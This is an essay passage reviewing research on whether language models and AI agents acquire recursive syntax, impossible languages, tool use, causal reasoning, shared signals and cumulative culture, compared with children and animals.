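Small changes in a test can reverse its result. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that models scored below chance when a verb had to agree with its subject across a long nested structure. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a later test in which a researcher first showed the models two or eight example sentences. The larger model then outperformed people on almost all the nested structures.

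Language models still failed at some tasks in tests published in April 2026. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) gave models, including the GPT-5 series, an artificial language with ten levels of recursion. When meaningless tokens replaced the familiar keywords, all the models became much less accurate at matching nested instructions to their intended effects. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), the best model, o3, averaged 28 percent accuracy on formal grammars of increasing complexity. Both tests are much harder than understanding English, and we can't tell from either result how newer models would do.

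Even so, the evidence for nested structure is much stronger in models than in crows or macaques, which may have solved their bracket tests using simpler strategies.

### Languages that no human speaks

Chomsky's main objection is that language models learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, as he and two colleagues argued in a 2023 New York Times article. An impossible language breaks a pattern that linguists think all human languages follow. For example, it might put a marker exactly four words after the verb, whereas real grammatical rules depend on phrases, not on counting words.

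Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, set out what each result would mean. If models learn real languages more easily than impossible ones, then learners without a built-in grammar share some of the preferences that Chomsky attributes to a special human faculty, which would weaken the case for that faculty. If models learn both equally easily, they lack those preferences, and their success is weaker evidence about how people learn. That wouldn't show that people have a special faculty, though, because human preferences could also come from general memory limits or the demands of communication.

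Julie Kallini and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2024. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ordinary English and on altered versions with the words shuffled, reversed or marked by counting. They compared the results using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = *e*^(−average of ln *p*).

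Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. GPT-2 predicted ordinary English best.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell dispute what this shows. They point out that the model learned several of the altered languages almost as easily as English, and argue that the difficult ones were simply more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the original experiment, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every altered version was harder to learn than English. The two sides can agree on the figures and still disagree about how large a difference should matter.

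Later experiments have not settled whether language models learn real languages more easily than impossible ones. Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six impossible versions of each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The real language was easier than the version with neighbouring words swapped in eight of the nine cases, but easier than the version with whole sentences reversed in only two. They split text into tokens differently from Kallini's team and used different training settings, and they accept that such choices could have changed the result. In February 2026, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* again found that a small model learned natural language more efficiently than impossible versions.

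In November 2026, Jia, Zhang and colleagues tested larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on the matching ordinary English. Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are model families, and B stands for billions of parameters.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
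| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Marker placed by counting words | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Words shuffled at random | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning than on grammar. Their comparison doesn't clearly isolate the effect of size, because most of the drop is between model families that also differ in many other ways. Within the Qwen family, the gap for fixed shuffling stayed near 22 percent in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The larger models had also learned ordinary language before the experiment began.

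A simpler explanation doesn't involve meaning. Suppose a fixed, reversible rule rearranges the words of each sentence. Each altered sentence is then exactly as probable as the original, so a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both languages. Any gap reflects what the model has failed to learn, and a better learner should have a smaller one. Random shuffling can't be undone, so that gap would remain however good the model was. The figures for the larger models fit this well. We should therefore expect equal final scores from any sufficiently powerful learner, whether or not it resembles a human.

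How quickly a model learns may be more informative. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) reviews mixed results, including a study in which models eventually predicted real and altered languages about equally well but took longer to learn the altered ones. The hardest were those that disrupted patterns among neighbouring words. Models seem to learn more easily when words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages. But this preference would also help with many sequences other than language, so it is not a faculty for grammar.

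It's also unclear which languages people can learn. Futrell and Mahowald report that in a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that different brain regions process the two. If people can learn impossible languages by means other than those they use for real ones, a model's ability to learn impossible languages doesn't show that it learns real ones differently from people.

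### As much text as a child hears

Large models have the advantage of learning from far more language than children do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Bazin and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words, or 10 million a year. At that rate, a child would take between 10,000 and 100,000 years to hear as many words as a large model is trained on.

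Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument is that children hear too little to work out some rules of grammar unless something innate guides them. His classic example is the yes-or-no question. To turn "the boy who is sleeping is hungry" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the boy who is sleeping hungry?" A child who had heard only simple sentences might instead infer that the first "is" should move. Sentences that reveal the right rule are very rare in speech to children, but children typically follow it by about age five.

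If a general learner matched children on the same input, the argument would be much weaker. If it failed, it might lack a faculty for grammar, or it might lack something more general that children have. For instance, most children can see what people are talking about, and all of them interact with the people who talk to them.

In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Individual people score about 90 percent. Bazin and colleagues, who reviewed the results in September 2026, report that the best model they considered scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Some models went through the same text up to ten times,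 so they had more exposure than the word counts suggest.

Language models did worse on the rules at the centre of Chomsky's argument. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on text meant to resemble what children hear and read. They removed the sentences that directly reveal the rules. For comparison, they also trained a much simpler model that only counts sequences of up to five words. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right in February 2026. Guessing would get 50% right.

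| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Five-word model, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming yes-or-no questions | 56% | 54% | 57% |
| Where question words can move from | 68% | 72% | 61% |
| Who "himself" or "herself" refers to | 53% | 65% | 43% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 78% | 85% | 75% |

Yang and colleagues' transformers scored above chance on all four rules after training on only 10 million words. But the five-word model did slightly better than the transformer on questions, so the transformer's score there is not good evidence that it learned grammatical structure. Its results on question words and reflexives are stronger evidence, because the five-word model did much worse on both. Putting the revealing sentences back into the training data made no consistent difference, which suggests that the transformers learned something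 from indirect evidence. According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, a general learner could not reliably do this.

Models can learn the rules from larger amounts of text. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored over 90 percent in every category of the test. The team also gave small models help, including a built-in preference for syntactic trees, which improved their grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four rules. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that a special faculty is necessary.

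### Learned by general means, or copied from a special faculty?

Futrell and Mahowald make the best case that general learning is enough to acquire language. The same kind of network can learn many things besides language, so its preferences don't amount to a built-in grammar. Researchers have also examined and altered models' internal states, and found that hierarchical structure affects what the models produce. A learner trained only on strings of words can still find such structure, just as a child who hears only sounds can learn about more than sounds. Futrell and Mahowald accept that people may have innate preferences, even ones specific to language, but they reject the claim that a learner must begin with strict grammatical rules.

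The opposing argument is that people wrote the training text using whatever language faculty they have, so the results of that faculty are already throughout the data. From a trillion words of such text, a learner might reconstruct the patterns in a way no child could. The linguist Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learn language by reading everything humans have written, and asks why their minds should work like ours. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) adds that models don't explain why people find each further level of center-embedding harder, a difficulty that followers of Chomsky attribute to limited memory.

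Both cases are partly right. The models seem to do more than imitate, since they can follow six levels of nesting in sentences they are unlikely to have seen before, such as ones about mailmen seating waiters. They show that a learner can acquire recursive syntax without a human brain or strict built-in grammatical rules. But they have not shown that it can do so from as few words as a child encounters, which human ancestors had to do. Evolution may therefore have had to supply something more, perhaps a special operation such as Merge or just a more efficient way of learning.

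Models trained on text learn from an existing language, so they also skip the step that matters most for how likely language was to arise, which is inventing one. The first speakers had no language to learn from, and neither did the deaf children who invented homesign. Artificial agents that invent their own signals are closer to that situation than any model trained on human text.

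## Which abilities do AI systems acquire without human data, and which only with it?

Some AI systems learn without any human text, starting from random settings in a simulated world, and researchers can watch which abilities appear. This allows a rough comparison with recurrent traits and one-off innovations in evolution. An ability resembles a recurrent trait if AI systems built in different ways develop it without copying humans, and a one-off innovation if it appears only in systems that learned from human data or only when designers add special arrangements.

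Someone has to arrange every experiment, so "special" can't cover everything the experimenter sets up. Competition, varied surroundings and a shortage of time are ordinary pressures that animals face too. Special conditions include a tutor who already knows the answer and an outside judge who picks the best pupil in each generation.

A success without human data is also stronger evidence than the lack of one. A company that wants a program to write English will train it on English, so few people have tried other methods. But even a success shows only that some learner can acquire the ability with enough practice, not that natural selection would produce such a learner.

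### Boxes, ramps and hide-and-seek

The best-known example of tool use learned without human data comes from a game of hide-and-seek at the AI company OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a reward. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were hidden and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The agents were never rewarded directly for touching objects.

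The two teams went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls to make shelters, and locking them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers learned to move ramps to the shelters and jump in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.
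5. After 380 million games in all, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride a box only because the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

The ramps nearly fit the biologists' definition of a tool, since they are loose objects that the seekers moved to achieve a goal. A shelter of boxes is more like a nest. But the designers gave the agents one action that gripped the nearest object and another that locked it. Hunt and colleagues list fine control of objects among the abilities that few animal lineages have, and these agents did not have to develop it. The experiment therefore shows how readily tool use develops in an agent that can already handle objects.

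Even then, it didn't always develop. Fewer stages appeared when the worlds varied less from game to game. The program normally learned from 64,000 short stretches of play at a time, and versions that used 16,000 or 8,000 never learned to play properly.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills were useful outside the game, using tasks that involved memory, navigation and building. On several of these tasks, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or did better than new agents, but only modestly. By that measure, the agents' tool use was narrower than a New Caledonian crow's but more varied than an antlion's.

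Other researchers have found tool use with a different training scheme. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a team at the AI company DeepMind trained agents from scratch on a huge variety of games in a simulated three-dimensional world. The behaviours that emerged included simple tool use and experimenting by trial and error. Tool use therefore meets the test for a recurrent trait fairly well.

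### Learning what causes what

The hide-and-seek agents learned by trial and error over hundreds of millions of games. Sceptics explain crows dropping stones into water in much the same way, and the game shows how far such learning can go. A seeker could learn to ride a box to a shelter without knowing why the trick works, even though it appears to understand boxes and walls. Elaborate tool use is therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning in both AI systems and animals.

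A better test gives each problem its own pattern of causes, so that no fixed habit can earn the reward. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network on many small puzzles of this kind in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019). On puzzles it had never seen, the network chose informative interventions, inferred causes from observation alone, and predicted what would have happened if things had gone differently.

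The network had no human examples to copy, but it had a long series of puzzles that rewarded it for finding the causes. Few animals grow up with anything like that. So causal reasoning can develop without human data, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often it would develop in environments that reward it less.

Language models have the opposite advantage, because they are trained on a great deal of writing about causes. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave models a test that psychologists use with children, in which the player tries objects on a machine to find out which ones set it off. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough. They often went wrong when the machine needed two objects together, even when the evidence was just as good. Adults have a similar bias, and the models' answers resembled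 adults' answers more than children's. The models most likely picked up the bias from human writing. Newer models may score higher, but the shared bias is still a clue that the ability came from human data.

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 language-model agents at the chip company NVIDIA that worked on a research problem for nearly 12 days, running their own experiments. In a typical report, an agent stated the one thing it had changed, the result it expected and the result it got. After doubling one ingredient of the method made the results worse, the agents recorded four controlled variations to back up the finding. This is causal learning by intervention, the ability that Taylor's group looked for in crows and did not find. The agents were less thorough about hidden causes, and when progress stalled, they proposed several explanations but ran no independent test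 of any of them.

These agents learned experimental method from human writing, so we can't tell from their skill whether they would have developed it without that writing. The only evidence on that comes from much simpler networks and puzzles.

### Signals without a language to copy

Agents can invent shared signals with no language to learn from. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) drew two agents at a time from a population and showed both the same scene, such as three colours. The speaker sent one of 100 meaningless symbols to indicate one of the colours, and the listener had to pick that colour. Both earned a reward if the listener chose correctly; otherwise, the listener found out the right answer. In the full version, listeners also learned to imitate speakers, becoming more likely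 to send the same symbol in the same situation.

The team measured how often communication succeeded and how likely two agents were to use the same symbol for the same scene. The table shows results for ten agents after two million interactions. In the version with fixed roles, half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened.

| Arrangement | Colours: success | Colours: same symbol | Faces: success | Faces: same symbol |
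|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks and listens, with imitation | 99.1% | 93.2% | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Everyone speaks and listens, no imitation | 99.5% | 76.5% | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Fixed speakers and listeners | 97.4% | 5.8% | 88.5% | 13.8% |

When each agent was only a speaker or only a listener, each speaker developed its own code and the listeners learned all of them, so they could communicate without a common code. When every agent had to both speak and listen, they developed a largely shared code even without imitation. This condition is not unusual, since many animals both make and respond to the same signals. In a test with pictures of everyday objects, populations of 1,000 agreed on symbols about as well as populations of ten.

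Shared codes were also easier to pass on. A newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to learn a code that had developed without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 for one that had developed with the strongest imitation.

The colour results are the cleaner evidence because the agents received each colour as just three numbers. For faces, the agents relied on a network that other researchers had already trained on images, so those agents had some indirect help from human data.

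Each message was a single symbol, so none of these codes could be compositional. One symbol went with faces that were smiling, young and blond, and another with faces that were male, grey-haired and not young, but neither symbol had a part that meant "young" or "smiling".

Adding a pressure for codes to be easy to learn can make them compositional, meaning built from reusable parts. Toquebiau and colleagues describe an older line of simulations in which each generation learns a code from a limited number of examples. Codes that are easy to learn survive, and a code with reusable parts is easier to learn than a list of unrelated words.

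An invented example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose that agents need to describe ten shapes in ten colours, or 100 combinations, and that each learner hears 30 examples chosen at random, with repeats allowed. If every combination has its own unrelated word, the share a learner can express is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

If each word instead has one part for the shape and another for the colour, a learner misses any given part only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). The learner needs both parts to express a combination, so it can express about 92 percent of combinations after one generation, whereas the community whose words lack these parts loses most of its vocabulary. The calculation assumes that learners can separate shape from colour and match each to a part of the word, which is a substantial ability.

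No child hears every possible sentence, so limited experience is an ordinary pressure. Learners without human data therefore seem able to develop compositional signals. But a code that puts a signal for a shape next to a signal for a colour is much simpler than a language in which phrases contain other phrases.

### Codes invented by agents that know English

Language-model agents can also invent compositional codes, although they already have a language when they start. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat a series of sick, cube-shaped aliens. One agent could see the symptoms and act on them, while the other had the instructions. Each character they sent used up one second.

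The agents wrote in English when they had 2,000 seconds, but often developed codes when they had 150 seconds and could discuss their performance between rounds. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used "@L12gA" as an instruction to sound a gentle tone at all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Tighter limits led to more codes with reusable parts. Agents could also produce and interpret new combinations of these parts, though not always correctly.

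Time pressure alone was not enough. Pairs that could not talk between rounds generally failed to treat the aliens in time, and pairs that could talk still failed more often than not. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, kept using English and never succeeded under the tight time limit.

The team then replaced one agent in each established pair with a newcomer, which could see up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. They also asked what symbols meant, with messages such as "P7?", and asked less often about terms they could work out from their parts. Learning an existing code was easier than inventing one, as with human writing. Even Llama 3.3, which had invented nothing, could partly learn a code that a stronger model had developed.

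Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. But the experiment is weak evidence about the origins of language, because the agents had already read about abbreviations, codes and grammar, and could use English to agree on a new system. Their codes are more like a shorthand that literate adults devise than like anyone's first words.

### Skill that builds up over generations

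Agents trained from scratch can accumulate skill over generations, with some help. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave agents three kinds of task: learning a hidden sequence of digits, visiting objects in a hidden order, and finding a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. In one version, every generation began with a new, untrained network that could watch the previous generation's best agent, constantly at first and then less and less until it worked alone.

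The team set a demanding standard. If there are *G* generations and each has *T* steps of experience, the last generation has to outperform one agent that has had all that experience itself:

score after *G* generations of *T* steps > score after one lifetime of *G* × *T* steps.

On the digit task, one generation of accumulation was enough to beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. On the route task, beating the single agent took two generations, and later generations improved less.

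Part of the gain came from starting again, because an agent that trains for a long time tends to settle too early on what it learned first. Resetting part of a single agent's network helped, and combining resets with generations helped more. Dalmaijer's simulated pigeons improved for a similar reason, as newcomers corrected habits that experienced navigators would have kept.

In the other version, the networks stayed fixed, and each generation could pass on only what it had found out over a few attempts at a new problem. This version needed more preparation because the agents first had to learn how to learn from others, which they did by watching an expert program that could see the whole problem. The expert had to make some mistakes, or the agents relied on it and explored too little. But if it was too erratic, they did not learn to make use of others at all.

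The expert removed the obstacle that Boyd and Richerson described, a lack of skills worth copying, so learning from others was useful from the start. In the main experiments, the researchers also chose which agent the next generation would watch. Both are artificial features of the test. Gradually ending the demonstrations is less artificial, since young animals also eventually have to manage without their parents.

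The version with untrained networks needed no expert, so accumulation in the basic sense comes fairly close to a recurrent trait, though someone still had to pick the best agent. Each attempt also had a fixed length or a shortest possible route, which limited how much any lineage could improve, so nothing in the experiment resembles open-ended culture.

Populations of language-model agents can produce much more varied results. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents must find food, can reproduce, and eventually die. They can also write texts that remain after their deaths, for later agents to read, change and build on. The models' parameters do not change, so anything that accumulates must do so in the texts. The study reports texts that branched into separate lineages, along with division of labour and attempts at government. Runs developed differently, and the study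 traces the differences to particular innovations and forms of organisation.

This looks more like human culture than a shorter route between cities does, but part of the resemblance comes from the agents' training text, which was full of laws, meetings and job titles. When such an agent proposes a rule for sharing food, it may be recalling an institution instead of inventing one. The same experiment with agents trained without human data would be far more informative, but nobody yet knows how to make such agents write anything worth building on.

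### What agents could do by late 2026

AI agents in practical use by late 2026 were language models with access to software. They could search files and write, run and debug programs. This was tool use only in a loose sense, because the agents handled no physical objects. They learned much of it from records of people doing the same work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these results with much longer and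 more open-ended tasks, and reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Models did less well when the task called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test means finding a new problem worth solving. In Winters and Charbonneau's model, culture grew without limit only when societies kept finding new problems as well as new solutions, so the AI models were weak in an ability that open-ended culture seems to need.

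### Who sets the problems?

AI agents now build on one another's results, most clearly on EinsteinArena, a website where they work on open mathematical problems. Every agent can see the best solutions so far, discuss them with others, and download the program that checks answers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that agents there set records on 11 problems between the site's launch in March 2026 and May.

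One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the answer is unknown, and the record was 593 until agents on EinsteinArena worked on the problem. One agent found a promising arrangement of 594 with small overlaps, and others reduced the overlaps. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then used a different method to almost eliminate them, noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution. Agents later raised the record to 604.

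This meets much of the test for cumulative culture. Later agents improved on earlier solutions, and Bianchi and colleagues attribute the largest gains to interaction between agents. But they did not test equally powerful agents working alone, so the size of the benefit of interaction is unknown.

People also chose the problems, wrote the checking programs and kept repairing them when agents exposed faults. For the spheres, they had to raise the precision of the calculation to 80 digits. After the agents reached 594, the researchers had agents extend the result.

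The NVIDIA project gives a more detailed record of who did what. Its 13 agents had to use other models to choose starting values for a new language model, without training the new model on any text. They had no manager and chose their own experiments, but could search a shared record of everyone's results. They published 1,703 contributions, including failures and checks of one another's work. Prediction error fell from 3.39 to 1.899, which closed 62 percent of the gap to a conventionally trained model.

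The best method was a collective product. It built on 144 earlier contributions, and 115 of the 144 links between contributions in its ancestry connected work by different accounts. But the first 18 scored contributions, all made within about 13 hours of the first attempt, produced roughly 98 percent of the improvement, and the other 1,106 produced the rest. Like the pigeons, the agents soon had little left to gain on their task.

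The agents also tended to concentrate on one idea. When more than a third of their activity belonged to a single group of similar experiments, the researchers, not the agents, noticed that the search had become too narrow. They added a display of neglected approaches and told eight agents to consult it. Within hours, one of those agents had a positive result from a part of the model that had contributed little before. Zhang and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the new instructions.

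Agents therefore build on one another's results through a shared record that any of them can read and extend. People design the institutions they work in, choose the problems and maintain the checks. This alone does not make the agents' work less cumulative, because individual human scientists also depend on journals, laboratories and funders they did not create. But human communities collectively created those institutions, and no population of agents has yet shown that it can keep choosing worthwhile problems and repairing its own standards without people.

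### Large models as cultural technology

If agents depend this much on human culture, perhaps they are part of it. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue for this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They say that people should see large models as a new way to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than primarily as intelligent agents.

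According to Shalizi (2025), ideas pass between minds only by taking some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A technology is cultural if it changes how that happens, as writing, printing and sound recording did. In Shalizi's view, language models do too, as "a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare the models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies.

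On this view, a language model that writes well or takes part in research, like the printing press, extends a culture that originated once, so it is not a second origin of human abilities. The view explains well where the models got their language and why they share human biases about causes.

The best objection to comparing AI systems to a library is that a library cannot add to its own collection. The agents could not have retrieved their arrangement of 604 spheres, because nobody had written it down. Developers also train today's models on more than human text. They use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Newsroom America credits this training for much of the models' progress in coding and mathematics. A model trained this way can find methods that were in no book, and the term "information retrieval" leaves out that novelty.

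Farrell and colleagues' view of the models is too narrow to describe what agents now do. The agents at NVIDIA did something very like choosing their next observations after reading what other agents had found. Farrell and colleagues could reply that telescopes also lead to discoveries and that people still decide where to point them, but telescopes do not make such choices. Their view is still right on the point that matters most here, because an agent that has learned from human text can extend human culture but cannot show how likely such a culture was to arise.

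### How independent are the AI cases?

Even systems trained without human data are not fully independent of one another. The hide-and-seek agents and the agents that accumulated skill over generations both used artificial neural networks and the same learning algorithm, PPO, and both came out of the same few decades of research. Similarly, animals whose eyes evolved separately inherited the same light-sensitive proteins.

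Their designers also had similar goals. Baker and colleagues filled their world with boxes and ramps, and Toquebiau and colleagues rewarded agents for understanding one another. The designers already knew what tools and signals were, and built worlds in which they would be useful. Researchers are also more likely to publish an experiment if an interesting ability appears. Ten successful experiments of this kind are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent origins.

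Designers' choices may also explain part of the match between animals and AI. Simple abilities are easier to study, so researchers have tried harder to produce them from scratch. The last column of the table rates the evidence for the pattern in AI with these problems in mind.

| Ability | Pattern in animals | Pattern in AI | Strength of the AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Recurrent, in four phyla | Appears without human data in agents that can already grip objects | Fairly strong |
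| Predicting the effects of one's own interventions | Best evidence from rats; disputed in crows | Appears without human data after training on many causal puzzles | Moderate |
| Inferring hidden causes | Disputed, with most evidence from one species of crow | Appears without human data only in small puzzles; language models draw on human text | Weak |
| Shared signals | Recurrent | Appear without human language when agents both send and receive | Strong |
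| Compositional signals | Unproven in bonobos; disputed in birds | Appear in simulations where learners get few examples; language models invent them under time pressure | Moderate |
| Improvement over generations | Present in pigeons, and probably in other animals | Appears without human data when researchers choose which agent the next generation watches | Moderate |
| Open-ended culture | Known only in humans | Not seen without human data; language-model agents extend human culture within human institutions | Weak, because few have tried to produce it from scratch |
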